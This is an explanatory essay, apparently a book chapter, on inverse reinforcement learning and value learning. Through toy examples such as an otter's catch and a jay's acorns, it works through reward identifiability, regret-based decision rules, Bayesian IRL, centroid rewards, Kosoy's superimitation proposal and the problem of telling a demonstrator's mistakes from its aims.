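Now a robot fishes on the otter's behalf. It can do everything the otter can and more, so $N$ contains $M$. The otter's behaviour settles what the robot should do if a single choice $\nu$ in $N$ is best under every compatible utility. The utilities that make $\nu$ best in $N$ form a cone of their own, $C_N(\nu)$, so the exact condition is

$$C_M(\mu) \subseteq C_N(\nu).$$

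Kosoy did not state this condition in the discussion, but it follows immediately from her definition.

There is an easier way to check it. In a game with finitely many moves, the condition holds exactly when every move away from $\nu$ is a scaled copy of a move away from $\mu$ that the demonstrator could have made. In symbols, for every $n$ in $N$ there must be some $m$ in $M$ and some $t \ge 0$ with

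$$n - \nu = t\,(m - \mu).$$

The demonstrator turned down the move from $\mu$ to $m$, so that move raises no compatible utility. Expected utility is linear, so the move from $\nu$ to $n$, which is a scaled copy, raises none either, and $\nu$ is at least as good as $n$. Conversely, suppose the move from $\nu$ to some $n$ is not a scaled copy of any move the demonstrator turned down. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives a utility that the move to $n$ raises but none of the refused moves do. That utility is compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour, and $\nu$ is not optimal for it.

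Suppose the robot has a net that brings in two kilos of each food. From $(2,2)$, every other option means less fish, less crab or both, and the otter turned down every move of that kind when it chose $(1,1)$. So the robot should use the net, whatever the weights are. If both weights are zero, all options tie, so the net is still optimal. The robot doesn't need to find the true weights, because any estimate from inside the cone leads it to the net.

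If the robot instead has a trap that brings in three kilos of fish and no crab, using it gains two kilos of fish over the otter's catch and loses one of crab. The otter never faced that trade. The trap is better than copying the otter if $w_2$ is less than twice $w_1$, and worse if it is more. A learner that takes the central weights, 1 and 1, scores the trap at 3 and the otter's catch at 2, so it uses the trap. If the true weights are 1 and 4, the trap earns 3, while copying would have earned 5.

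About 30% of the directions in the cone favour copying. The otter's behaviour doesn't determine how likely each direction is, so we can't treat this as a 30% chance that the otter's reward favours copying.

### What a richer set of choices reveals

Kosoy argued that, for a fixed set of outcomes and a fixed utility, the cone generally gets narrower as the game gets more complex, so $\hat u$ approximates $u$ well in a complex enough game. For an agent whose options form a regular polygon with $k$ sides, each corner has a cone $360/k$ degrees wide, which is 90 degrees for a square and 10 for a polygon with 36 sides. If the options form a disc, each point on the edge is best for only one direction, so the choice determines the ratio of the weights exactly.

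Giving the otter more options helps the learner only if they compete closely with the choice the otter made. The learner would learn nothing from a thousand more ways to bring home half a kilo of each food, because the otter has already turned down moves in that direction. Suppose instead that the otter could also have brought home 1.2 kilos of fish and 0.9 of crab. With weights of 1 and 4, this is worth 4.8 to it, so it still chooses $(1,1)$. But the learner now knows that the otter refused to give up 0.1 kilos of crab for another 0.2 of fish. The trap offers the same trade with ten times the amounts, so the robot should leave the trap alone and copy the otter.

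If the otter had accepted the small trade instead, the robot would have concluded by the same reasoning that it should use the trap. In either case, the otter's choice about a small trade settles whether the robot should make a catch that the otter could never have made, but only if the otter knew the trade was available. If a learner wrongly includes in $M$ an option the otter never noticed, it will mistake the otter's ignorance for a preference.

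Observing the otter in several situations can have the same effect. Each situation has its own cone, and the true utility must lie in all of them. If the otter chooses one kilo of crab over three kilos of fish, then $w_2$ is at least three times $w_1$. Together with what we learned from the square, this rules out the trap.

Something similar happens with softmax demonstrators, except that each environment leaves a flat set of possible rewards instead of a cone. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an angle to measure how much two environments differ in what they leave undetermined. The angle is zero if some change to the reward, other than adding a constant, goes undetected in both. The larger the angle, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to a third. Without further restrictions on the reward,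 a reward learned from only one environment never transfers exactly to all nearby environments, however small the neighbourhood.

Villin and colleagues bound the learner's loss in each environment by the product of two numbers. One measures how uncertain the reward estimate is. The other is large if good behaviour in that environment depends on parts of the reward the learner has little information about. The loss can therefore be small even when much of the reward is unknown, provided the unknown part makes little difference in that environment. This is a graded version of the inclusion condition, which also doesn't require a narrow cone. In the otter example, a cone 90 degrees wide was enough to settle the question of the net.

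### Outcomes the demonstrator could not reach

In the otter's case, the learner could draw conclusions about the trap because the same two weights apply to every catch. Suppose instead that each outcome has its own utility. If every distribution in $M$ gives outcome $o$ zero probability, then $u(o)$ appears in none of the comparisons that define the cone, so a compatible utility can assign $o$ any value.

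So no choice in $N$ can meet the inclusion condition if $N$ makes any such outcome possible. If $\nu$ gives $o$ some chance, $\nu$ isn't best for a utility that values $o$ low enough, because the learner could have avoided $o$ by staying within $M$. If $\nu$ gives $o$ no chance, it isn't best for a utility that values $o$ high enough. Without some assumption that connects new outcomes to old ones, even a perfect record of an optimal demonstrator never settles whether the learner should use its power to bring about a new one.

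Observed choices can settle how a more capable agent should use its power to change the odds of familiar outcomes. Suppose an otter can cross the river at a ford, where it has a 50% chance of getting home dry, or at a log, where it has a 70% chance, and it always uses the log. A robot that can carry it across with a 99% chance of keeping it dry should do so. This inference doesn't require the two outcomes to share any features.

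For new outcomes, the connection has to come from outside the observed behaviour. A list of features can supply it, but the list may be wrong in ways that only show up with the new ability. The otter might value its third kilo of fish much less than its first, and nothing it did within the unit square would reveal how much less. A weighted sum fits the square perfectly and gives a definite answer about the trap, but that answer depends on the assumption that weights which fit small catches also fit large ones.

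### The cost of acting on an estimate

If the compatible utilities disagree, a learner that optimises one of them can still limit its loss, as long as its estimate is close to the truth. Let $\nu^*$ be the best choice in $N$ under the true utility $u$, and $\hat\nu$ the best under the estimate $\hat u$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu^*}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu}[u] \ \le\ 2\,\|u - \hat u\|_\infty,$$

where $\|u - \hat u\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the utility of any outcome that $N$ can reach. As with the fox's rewards, the factor of 2 is there because the learner can misjudge both the best choice and its own.

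With true weights of 1 and 4 and estimated weights of 1 and 1, the robot underestimates the utility of each kilo of crab by 3. The catches it can make with the trap or by copying the otter contain at most one kilo of crab, so the largest error is 3 and the bound is 6. Adding 1.5 to the estimated utility of every catch doesn't change any decision, but it cuts the largest error to 1.5 and the bound to 3. The robot's actual loss is 2.

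The robot's loss can grow with its abilities even if its estimate stays the same. Suppose it can now bring in either ten kilos of each food or thirty kilos of fish alone. It still chooses the fish, which earns 30 under the true weights, when the other catch would have earned 50. Its loss rises from 2 to 20. But copying the otter would have earned only 5, so the robot serves the otter six times as well by acting on the wrong weights as it would by copying.

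How much a learner can guarantee depends on the width of the cone. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) shows this with a round cone, in which every compatible direction lies within an angle $\alpha$ of a central axis. The learner chooses between two options that are one unit apart. The first option is better by $\sin\alpha$ under one extreme direction, and the second is better by the same amount under the opposite extreme. The learner may therefore lose $\sin\alpha$ whichever option it takes, however it estimates the direction. This loss is 0.71 for the square's cone, where $\alpha$ is 45 degrees, and 0.38 for the octagon's.

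Papers differ on which utility in the cone counts as central. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* favours the "circumcentre", which minimises the distance to the furthest compatible direction. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) proposes an "incentre", partly because real data are noisy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) studies averages of the kind Kosoy had in mind.

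### A committee as the demonstrator

Kosoy came up with the cone to answer Christiano, who had asked what result her approach would give for a committee of several people. The right answer would seem to be the outcome of some bargaining among the members, and he didn't see how to get that outcome by asking which preferences the committee serves most effectively.

Her answer starts from the assumption that the members cooperate well enough to make a Pareto-efficient choice, which means that no option in $M$ would make one member better off without making another worse off. If the members' utilities are $u_1, \dots, u_n$, there are then weights $c_i$, none of them negative and summing to 1, such that

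$$\sum_i c_i u_i \in C_M(\mu).$$

This holds because the combinations of utilities the committee can reach form a convex set. An efficient choice lies on the set's upper edge, and a line or plane that touches the set there gives the weights. If the cone is narrow, any utility the learner takes from it will be close to this weighted sum. Optimising the weighted sum over $N$ gives a result that is Pareto efficient for the same members, at least if every weight is positive, so Kosoy suggested viewing the procedure as a kind of bargaining.

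She also pointed out as a weakness that Nash bargaining, one standard account of bargaining, doesn't carry over from $M$ to $N$. Nash bargaining picks the option with the largest product of the members' gains. For example, a town committee has two members, one who cares only about the library and one who cares only about the park. Their budget allows any library quality $x$ and park quality $y$ with $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$, and with no agreement they get neither. They settle on the Nash bargain, 0.71 of each, which also maximises the sum $x + y$, so the learner infers equal weights.

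Then the learner finds a way to build libraries three times as good for the same money, so the options are now those with $x^2/9 + y^2 \le 1$.

| Rule | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's original choice | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maximise the inferred sum in $N$ | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| Nash bargain in $N$ | 2.12 | 0.71 |

The inferred sum leads to an efficient result, but the member who cares about the park ends up worse off than before the learner offered to help. A committee that had been adding up its members' utilities would approve of this, but one that had been bargaining would not, even though the two behave identically in $M$. Kosoy said she wasn't sure whether this was a serious flaw. It looks serious for anyone who wants to help a group without taking sides, since only the limit on what the committee could do had protected the park.

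Christiano's main objection was that real committees seldom reach an efficient compromise. He agreed that, under suitable conditions, rational agents will eventually converge on behaviour that is optimal for some utility function, but he thought that assuming they have already done so "is dodging the difficulty".

In the cone example, suppose the town committee argues for months and ends up with 0.5 of each, although it could have had 0.71 of each. No weighting of library and park makes that choice optimal except zero for both. With those weights, every option in $N$ is equally good, so the learner has no guidance. If we let each outcome have its own utility, the choice could also mean that the committee wanted exactly a half-good library and a half-good park. A learner that accepted this explanation would build exactly those, even if it could build much better ones.

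Christiano didn't see how to recover the efficient compromise from an inefficient committee's decisions except by working out how its members would reflect on the matter and then running that process. His own approach did this directly, which requires predictions of what people would conclude after long reflection, but no theory of what kind of agents they are. Kosoy replied that inverse optimisation, done properly, would recover the results of long deliberation implicitly. If she is right, her approach has an advantage over Christiano's, because the learner doesn't have to specify in advance how the committee should deliberate. But in the exchange she supported this claim only with a sketched model of agents with limited reasoning and a small worked case.

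He also worried about a problem that would remain even if the learner knew the utility function completely. Suppose someone strongly dislikes text that contains a hidden message. Some ways of producing text reliably insert one, but a well-hidden message looks like random variation. The learner could then know exactly what the person wants and still be unable to tell whether its own output is good.

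Kosoy responded by considering only utility functions for which a program can generate situations and a way to score the learner's response to them, so that the learner could train on such examples. Christiano doubted that this could work for human values. The examples would need simulated people as sophisticated as real ones, at least as far as the learner could tell, and he expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate people like that. Kosoy thought the simulated people would only need to be as detailed as the learner's own model of people.

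### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy later built a proposal for aligning AI, Physicalist Superimitation, around improving an observed policy. (An earlier version was called PreDCA, and she has since renamed the proposal Computational Superimitation.) "Superimitation" means taking another agent's policy and producing behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. She contrasts this with most IRL research, where the learner usually aims to do as well as the demonstrator, or better only because it is less noisy.

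To superimitate an agent, the learner has to choose among all the utilities that fit its policy, and Kosoy proposes a measure of agency for this. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$, and let $V_\pi(U)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$ under utility function $U$, given some fixed beliefs about the environment. The measure is

$$g(\pi) = \sup_U \Big[ \min_{\pi' :\, V_{\pi'}(U) \,\ge\, V_\pi(U)} K(\pi') \ -\ K(U) \Big].$$

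The first term is the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ by $U$, and the second is the length of the simplest description of $U$. A utility scores well if it has a short description but only complex policies do as well by it as $\pi$ does. The utilities with the highest scores are the candidates for what the agent wants.

This measure gives low scores to two of the unhelpful members of the cone. If $U$ is zero everywhere, the simplest policy serves it as well as any other, so its score is about zero or less. If $U$ just rewards doing whatever $\pi$ does, then describing $U$ takes about as long as describing $\pi$, and the score is again about zero or less. However, a reader pointed out in the discussion of the proposal that a program that finds the best policy by brute-force search can be very short, so an extremely capable agent might get a low score. Kosoy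 already knew of this problem. She regards this version as a toy model and expects a realistic one to account for how long programs take to run.

Kosoy also conjectured that if one policy is exactly optimal for two computable utility functions, the two must agree locally, up to scale and an added constant. Another reader asked whether one could change the utility far from anything the optimal policy does, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as she had stated it. If we set any utility to zero after some action the agent never takes, the same policy stays optimal. Knowing which actions an agent rejects can limit how good those actions could be, but it leaves much about the utility after them undetermined.

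Even a corrected conjecture would leave a practical difficulty. Kosoy expects that the utility can be inferred more or less exactly only as $g$ goes to infinity, but in that limit the agent is already optimal, so the learner can't improve on it. For any real agent, errors in the inferred utility might cancel whatever the learner gains by optimising it. The learner therefore needs some advantage over the agent it imitates. It could have more actions or observations, which is the step from $M$ to $N$. Kosoy finds this somewhat disappointing on its own, because a superhuman AI should also be better at thinking. She prefers to model the advantage as faster computing hardware, or hardware that can run computations the original agent can't.

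The rest of the proposal concerns whom to imitate. An AI that has only its own sensor readings must first work out which processes in the world are agents, and which of those is its user. Kosoy does this with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent's hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, and the agent itself has no special place. The AI would identify the user as the agent with which it first exchanges signals in a tight loop, each seeing what the other does. It would then serve the aims that the user had before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user.

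In a review printed with *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. She also named the strongest objection to its underlying theory, that the theory's "monotonicity principle" seemed to contradict human preferences. The principle requires that an agent never count the running of a computation as bad. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that remove this requirement.

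The proposal is still informal. It describes what an AI should optimise but gives no algorithm for doing so, and its guarantees depend on unproved conjectures. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application for her two-person research group, Kosoy lists it as "one candidate approach" and says the group is currently focusing on more basic theory, such as how agents can reason about their own computations.

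The group's published work is on those foundations. PMLR's *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory* include a paper by Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel on regret bounds for robust decision making, and the *Conference Program* for the following year's meeting lists her work on "ambiguous" online learning. Kosoy has said she hopes her group will eventually build a superintelligent AI on this basis, but only after the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have held up in theory and in scaled-down models. Even then, she would go ahead only if there were no time for stronger validation because an unaligned system was about to emerge elsewhere and its developers refused to pause.

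## What should a learner do when the possible rewards disagree?

The otter's robot can copy the otter's catch, a kilo each of fish and crab, or use a trap that brings in three kilos of fish and no crab. To compare rules for making this choice, we fix the scale of the reward by letting a kilo of fish be worth $t$ and a kilo of crab $1-t$. The otter's behaviour fits any $t$ from 0 to 1. Copying is always worth 1 and the trap is worth $3t$, so the trap is better if $t$ is above one third.

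In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli sort the existing rules into three main groups. The learner can plan with any reward that fits, guard against the least favourable one, or do well on average over all of them. Write $F$ for the feasible set and

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(r) - V^{\pi}(r)$$

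for what the learner loses in the new environment by following $\pi$ if the true reward is $r$. If the new environment has constraints, such as a limit on fuel, both policies must respect them.

### Any reward, the worst reward or the average

A learner that plans with any fitting reward is in effect solving

$$\min_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in F}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, r).$$

Lazzati and Metelli call this "best-case" because it works if the chosen reward is the true one. They put maximum entropy IRL in this group, and cite experiments in which such methods failed to generalise. The robot might settle on $t = 0.2$ and copy the otter, or on $t = 0.5$ and use the trap, and the objective doesn't favour either. If the demonstrator is optimal, $F$ also contains the zero reward, under which no policy has any regret, so the objective rules out no policy. Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins narrows the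 choice, but Lazzati and Metelli class it as a heuristic justified mainly by imitation.

The cautious learner minimises its largest possible regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in F \cap B}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, r),$$

where $B$ is a bounded set, such as all rewards between −1 and 1. If the robot copies the otter, it loses 2 when $t = 1$. If it always uses the trap, it loses 1 when $t = 0$. It can do better by choosing at random. If it uses the trap with probability $q$, it loses $q$ on average when $t = 0$ and $2(1-q)$ when $t = 1$. These are equal at $q = 2/3$, and the average loss is then never more than 2/3, whatever $t$ is.

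The rule needs a bounded set of rewards because doubling a reward doubles the regret. Without bounds, the largest regret can be infinite for every policy, and the rule can't choose between them. But the answer can depend on the bounds. Suppose a kilo of fish is worth 1 and a kilo of crab can be worth anything from 0.1 to 10. Copying now loses at most 1.9 and using the trap loses up to 8, so the robot should use the trap only 19% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it isn't clear what bias a given choice of $B$ introduces. They add that the rule can be too conservative and that the calculation is hard in general.

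Lazzati and Metelli had proposed the rule earlier in 2025, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They measure how much performance a learner can lose because its feedback leaves several rewards equally plausible. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles problems in which the learner must assess a preference between two policies, and they prove bounds on the data and the number of iterations it needs.

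The remaining group of methods gives each reward a weight $w(r)$ and minimises the average regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \int_F w(r)\,\text{Reg}(\pi, r)\,dr.$$

If every $t$ from 0 to 1 has the same weight, the robot should always use the trap.

| What the robot does | Largest loss | Average loss | Worst result compared with the otter's own catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the otter | 2 | 0.67 | The same |
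| Uses the trap with probability 2/3 (minimax regret) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 worse |
| Always uses the trap (average regret) | 1 | 0.17 | 1 worse |

Copying is the only choice that never leaves the otter worse off than if it had fished for itself. In Syed and Schapire's game, the learner maximises its guaranteed lead over the demonstrator, so the robot would copy the otter, for a guaranteed lead of zero. Minimax regret measures losses against the best the robot could have done, so a robot that follows it will risk bringing home food the otter doesn't want in order to avoid missing a large gain. A designer who is replacing something that already works may care more about the comparison with the otter.

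### Why one reward is enough for the average

Averaging over infinitely many rewards looks like a lot of work, but Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that the learner only has to plan once, using the mean reward. A fixed policy visits each state with certain discounted frequencies, and its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Its average value over many rewards is therefore its value under the average reward. In the average regret, the term for the best possible policy doesn't depend on what the learner does, which leaves

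$$\text{average regret of } \pi = \text{constant} - V^{\pi}(\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. The mean of $t$ is 0.5, so the trap scores 1.5 and copying scores 1. The difference of 0.5 is also the difference between their average losses in the table. (Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states, but their proof works only if the losses are added.)

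Their weights come from Bayes' theorem. The learner updates a prior $P(R)$ on each choice it observes, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \ \propto\ P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a;R)\big)}.$$

Suppose a learner knows that the bee's lime tree is worth 10 and thinks the clover is equally likely to be worth 6 or 9.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bee would pick the lime tree on 80% of flights if the clover is worth 6, and on 47% if it is worth 9.5. If the bee picks the lime tree on eight of ten flights, the odds are about nine to one in favour of 6, and the mean reward for the clover is 6.3. When the wind strengthens so that only three flights in ten get through, this mean gives the clover a value of 5.7 and the lime tree 7.3. The learner correctly goes to the lime tree, whereas the observer who had settled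 on a reward of 9 went to the clover.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a distribution concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward range if a few states are goals. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked, for example, makes no difference once the player has the treasure. They also show that when the demonstrator is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours small rewards.

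The posterior distribution rarely has a convenient formula, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, so learners approximate it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and accepts or rejects it based on how probable it is relative to the current one. It also keeps track of the best policy for the current reward. That policy usually needs only a small correction after a step, so PolicyWalk doesn't have to compute each one from scratch. The average of the rewards it visits estimates the posterior mean.

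The Bayesian learner was tested on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two types of demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. With both, the learner's rewards were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward relative to the optimal policy.

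### When the mean contradicts the demonstrator

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), object that planning with the posterior mean reward can lead a learner to depart from the behaviour it was shown. In their example, five states form a chain with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, while the other returns to the left end. The demonstrator always takes the first action, which is optimal. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, a learner that plans with the posterior mean takes the second action at the left end. With a uniform prior, it also takes that action in the next state. Planning with the most probable reward gives the correct policy in both cases, so Choi and Kim recommend using that instead.

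They blame the averaging, because the mean includes many rewards that don't fit the demonstrations. But those rewards have weight only because the behavioural model allows for mistakes. A learner that assumes the demonstrator may well have erred should, by that assumption, sometimes overrule the demonstrator. This couldn't have happened if the learner had assumed an optimal demonstrator, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so their mean also makes that policy optimal. The example therefore shows the harm of underestimating a demonstrator more than a fault in the mean.

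Choi and Kim's method also did better in most of their experiments on grids. With the correct prior, it lost less than the mean reward did in all four settings where they could run both. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 versus 2.21) and small in the other three. The mean came from sampling, so some of the difference may be due to the sampler. Choosing the most probable reward doesn't help with the trap, because all values of $t$ are equally probable if the otter is optimal and the prior is uniform.

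### A uniform prior is not neutral

The result of giving every reward the same weight depends on how we describe the rewards, even though equal weights seem natural for a learner that knows nothing. Suppose we know only that a kilo of either food is worth at most ten times as much to the otter as a kilo of the other. If we set fish at 1 and spread the value of crab evenly from 0.1 to 10, the mean for crab is 5.05, and the robot should copy the otter. If we instead set crab at 1 and spread the value of fish evenly over the same range, we cover exactly the same tastes, but the robot should use the trap.

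Lazzati and Metelli found a related problem in the uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest for learners with no other information. It gives some policies more weight than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. In their example, a very patient toad lives in a garden where it can eat only slugs, but it can move permanently to a pond where it can eat either flies or worms. If we draw a reward for each food at random between −1 and 1, the food with the highest reward is at the pond two times in three. The prior therefore favours leaving simply because the pond has more kinds of food. The toad has four policies, since it has two options in each place. Each policy that involves leaving has a probability of 1/3, and each that involves staying has a probability of only 1/6.

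Their own prior gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. As in Metelli and colleagues' formula for the feasible set, they describe each reward by the value of every state and the shortfall of every action the demonstrator doesn't take. They then limit the values and shortfalls instead of the rewards, and scale the limits so that every deterministic policy accounts for the same volume of rewards. Similar priors treat all softmax policies equally, as long as no action is too rare.

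Lazzati and Metelli's paper calls this prior a mathematical tool. It can't be a belief about the toad, because it changes with the map and the toad's tastes presumably don't. Lazzati and Metelli also show that the prior can be biased in the environment where the learner will act. In their two-policy example, it gives the policies equal weight in the old environment but, with suitable limits, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in the new one.

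This kind of neutrality may also matter little. Once the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, how probable that policy was beforehand is irrelevant. Lazzati and Metelli's appendix supports this, since changing the weights on the policies alters the mean reward only in states the demonstrator never visits. In the states the demonstrator does visit, the mean reward depends on how the prior spreads weight among the rewards that fit the policy. Lazzati and Metelli make a further choice about that spread when they centre the range of possible state values on zero.

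### A point for doing what the demonstrator did

This choice leads to very simple formulas for the mean reward, which they call the centroid. After rescaling, it is as follows.

| Assumed demonstrator | Mean reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimal, always taking one action per state | 1 if the demonstrator takes $a$ in $s$, 0 if it takes another action, $1/A$ if it never visits $s$ |
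| Maximum causal entropy | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

Here $A$ is the number of actions, and the last two rows assume that the demonstrator visits every state. For the lizard, the formula in the second row gives the short-sighted reward we got earlier by setting $v$ to zero. This is because the values are as likely to be positive as negative, so averaging over them removes any sign that the demonstrator was acting for the sake of what came next.

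Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the behavioural model is right, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. The learner therefore does better than a noisy demonstrator. For example, the learner that watched the bee choose the lime tree 80% of the time would choose it every time.

In a new environment, the learner keeps copying the demonstrator. If an optimal demonstrator has visited every state, the centroid gives its action a full point everywhere, so copying it is optimal under the centroid however the environment changes. The same holds for the most frequent action of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Suppose a bee always flies to the lime tree, and the wind then strengthens until only one flight in ten gets through. The clover is now the better choice, with a value of 5.4 compared with 4.7. The learner will still try for the lime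 tree, even if no flight could ever reach it, because the centroid rewards flying in that direction whether or not the bee arrives.

Optimizing the centroid leads to less obvious behavior if the demonstrator has visited only some of the states. Suppose a demonstrator drives a cart along a track from position 1 to position 4 and stays there. Someone then reverses the controls, so "right" moves the cart left and "left" moves it right. A learner with $\gamma = 0.95$ presses "left" until it reaches position 4, where it earns a point at every step by staying. A learner with $\gamma = 0.7$ discounts those later points too heavily to make the trip. Instead, it presses "right" at position 1, which earns a point but sends it backwards, then returns to position 1 and repeats this. Most people who had watched the demonstrator would say that only the first learner had understood the task.

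Lazzati and Metelli's simulations also reversed the arrows, on grids of 100 cells. They compared their policy with one that matches, as closely as the new grid allows, how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The two were much alike, and both tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the cells it had visited. The main difference was that the matching policy gave more weight to the cells visited most, whereas theirs treated all visited cells equally. The simulations illustrate what the rule does, but they don't measure how well it serves a demonstrator's true reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu, Luo and Levine had already considered the $\log \pi$ reward in 2017 and found that it could cause errors in new environments.

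One advantage of the centroid is that it is easy to estimate. The learner needs only recorded demonstrations and no model of the environment. For an optimal demonstrator, it recovers the centroid exactly, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

trajectories, where $n$ is the number of states the demonstrator can reach and $p$ is the smallest chance that a trajectory passes through any one of them. With 50 states, a $p$ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, 70 trajectories are enough, provided that each has at least as many steps as the environment has states. Softmax demonstrators require more, because the learner must also estimate how often they take each action. This guarantee concerns the distance to the centroid, which may itself be far from the demonstrator's reward.

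### When the learner knows less than the demonstrator

The same difficulty arises when the environment doesn't change but the learner sees less of it than the demonstrator does. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and the other with a tiger (a reward of −100). The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the door with the gold. The learner doesn't know, but it can first listen for the tiger, for a reward of −1. If it copies the demonstrator, it sees only that both doors are often opened, so it picks one at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. If it listens first and its hearing is perfect, it gets 9.

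A demonstrator that knows where the tiger is will never listen, whether the penalty for listening is 1 or 1,000, so the penalty can't be inferred from its behaviour. Vuorio and colleagues therefore ask the designer for a separate prior over the penalty for exploring. They combine this prior with the posterior from the demonstrations, and the learner plans with the average of the combined distribution. If it has the right values for the gold and the tiger, it will listen before opening a door as long as it expects the penalty to be below 55. Even a rough prior leads to the right behaviour here, because the true penalty is far below 55. In their experiments, the learner explored when it knew less than the demonstrator, and otherwise learned to act optimally from the demonstrations.

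### Certainty about the reward and certainty about the policy

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, wrote a proposal for IRL in general environments and later discussed this kind of uncertainty online with Rohin Shah. Cohen pointed out that if several utility functions explain the behaviour equally well, a Bayesian learner will never become certain which is right, even with unlimited data. Shah agreed, but asked why the learner would need to be certain about the utility function if it was certain about the policy. Cohen answered that perhaps they didn't disagree, and that he had been trying to make a different point.

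Shah is right whenever the same policy is optimal under every reward the learner still considers possible. This is the case when the robot has the net, or when a learner only has to replace an optimal demonstrator in the same environment.

But in the case of the trap, the robot is certain only about the otter's policy, and it needs to be certain about its own. Cohen's point matters here. If the otter is optimal, every day's catch is equally probable under every $t$, so the posterior is the same as the prior however long the robot watches. If one robot's prior had a mean $t$ of 0.2 and another's had a mean of 0.5, they could watch the same otter forever, and the first would still copy it while the second used the trap. To settle which is right, they would need another kind of evidence, which they could get by offering the otter extra fish in exchange for its crab.

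## Can a demonstrator's mistakes be told apart from its aims?

Offering the otter extra fish for its crab shows what the otter wants only if it chooses sensibly. If it refuses out of habit or misjudges the amounts, a learner trying to serve the otter better than the otter serves itself should ignore the refusal. So the learner needs to know which of the demonstrator's choices are mistakes.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which first appeared in 2015, Christiano argued that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a demonstrator's mistakes from its aims. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner had to find only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but he thought even this problem was wide open.

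Suppose a jay buries ten acorns in autumn and digs up eight in winter. A robot with a perfect memory could dig up all ten, but it should do so only if the jay forgot the other two rather than leaving them on purpose. The robot sees the same behaviour in both cases. A more accurate model of the jay doesn't help, because even a perfect one predicts eight acorns, and a robot that follows it will dig up eight. To do better, the robot needs a model of the jay's errors so that it knows which parts of the behaviour to drop. For this reason Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

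The error models in use are simple, such as random noise with a bias towards better actions. Christiano thinks they are good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The human brain is a set of interacting processes produced by evolution, not a rational agent with some noise added. The most principled answer to what it optimises may be "reproductive success", which isn't the aim that inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover. Ordinary machine learning can't supply the error model, because it scores models by how well they predict decisions, and prediction doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

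### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong formalised this worry in theorems in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They use the term "planner" for a behavioural model that the learner has to discover rather than assume. A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

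Every reward is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because a planner could return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Here are four explanations of the jay, with what each implies for the robot.

| How the jay plans | What the jay wants | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, but it forgets two hiding places | To eat acorns | Dig up all ten |
| Perfectly | To do exactly what it does | Dig up the same eight |
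| It pursues the opposite of what it wants, and forgets two hiding places | Not to eat acorns | Dig up none |
| It ignores what it wants | Nothing | Anything |

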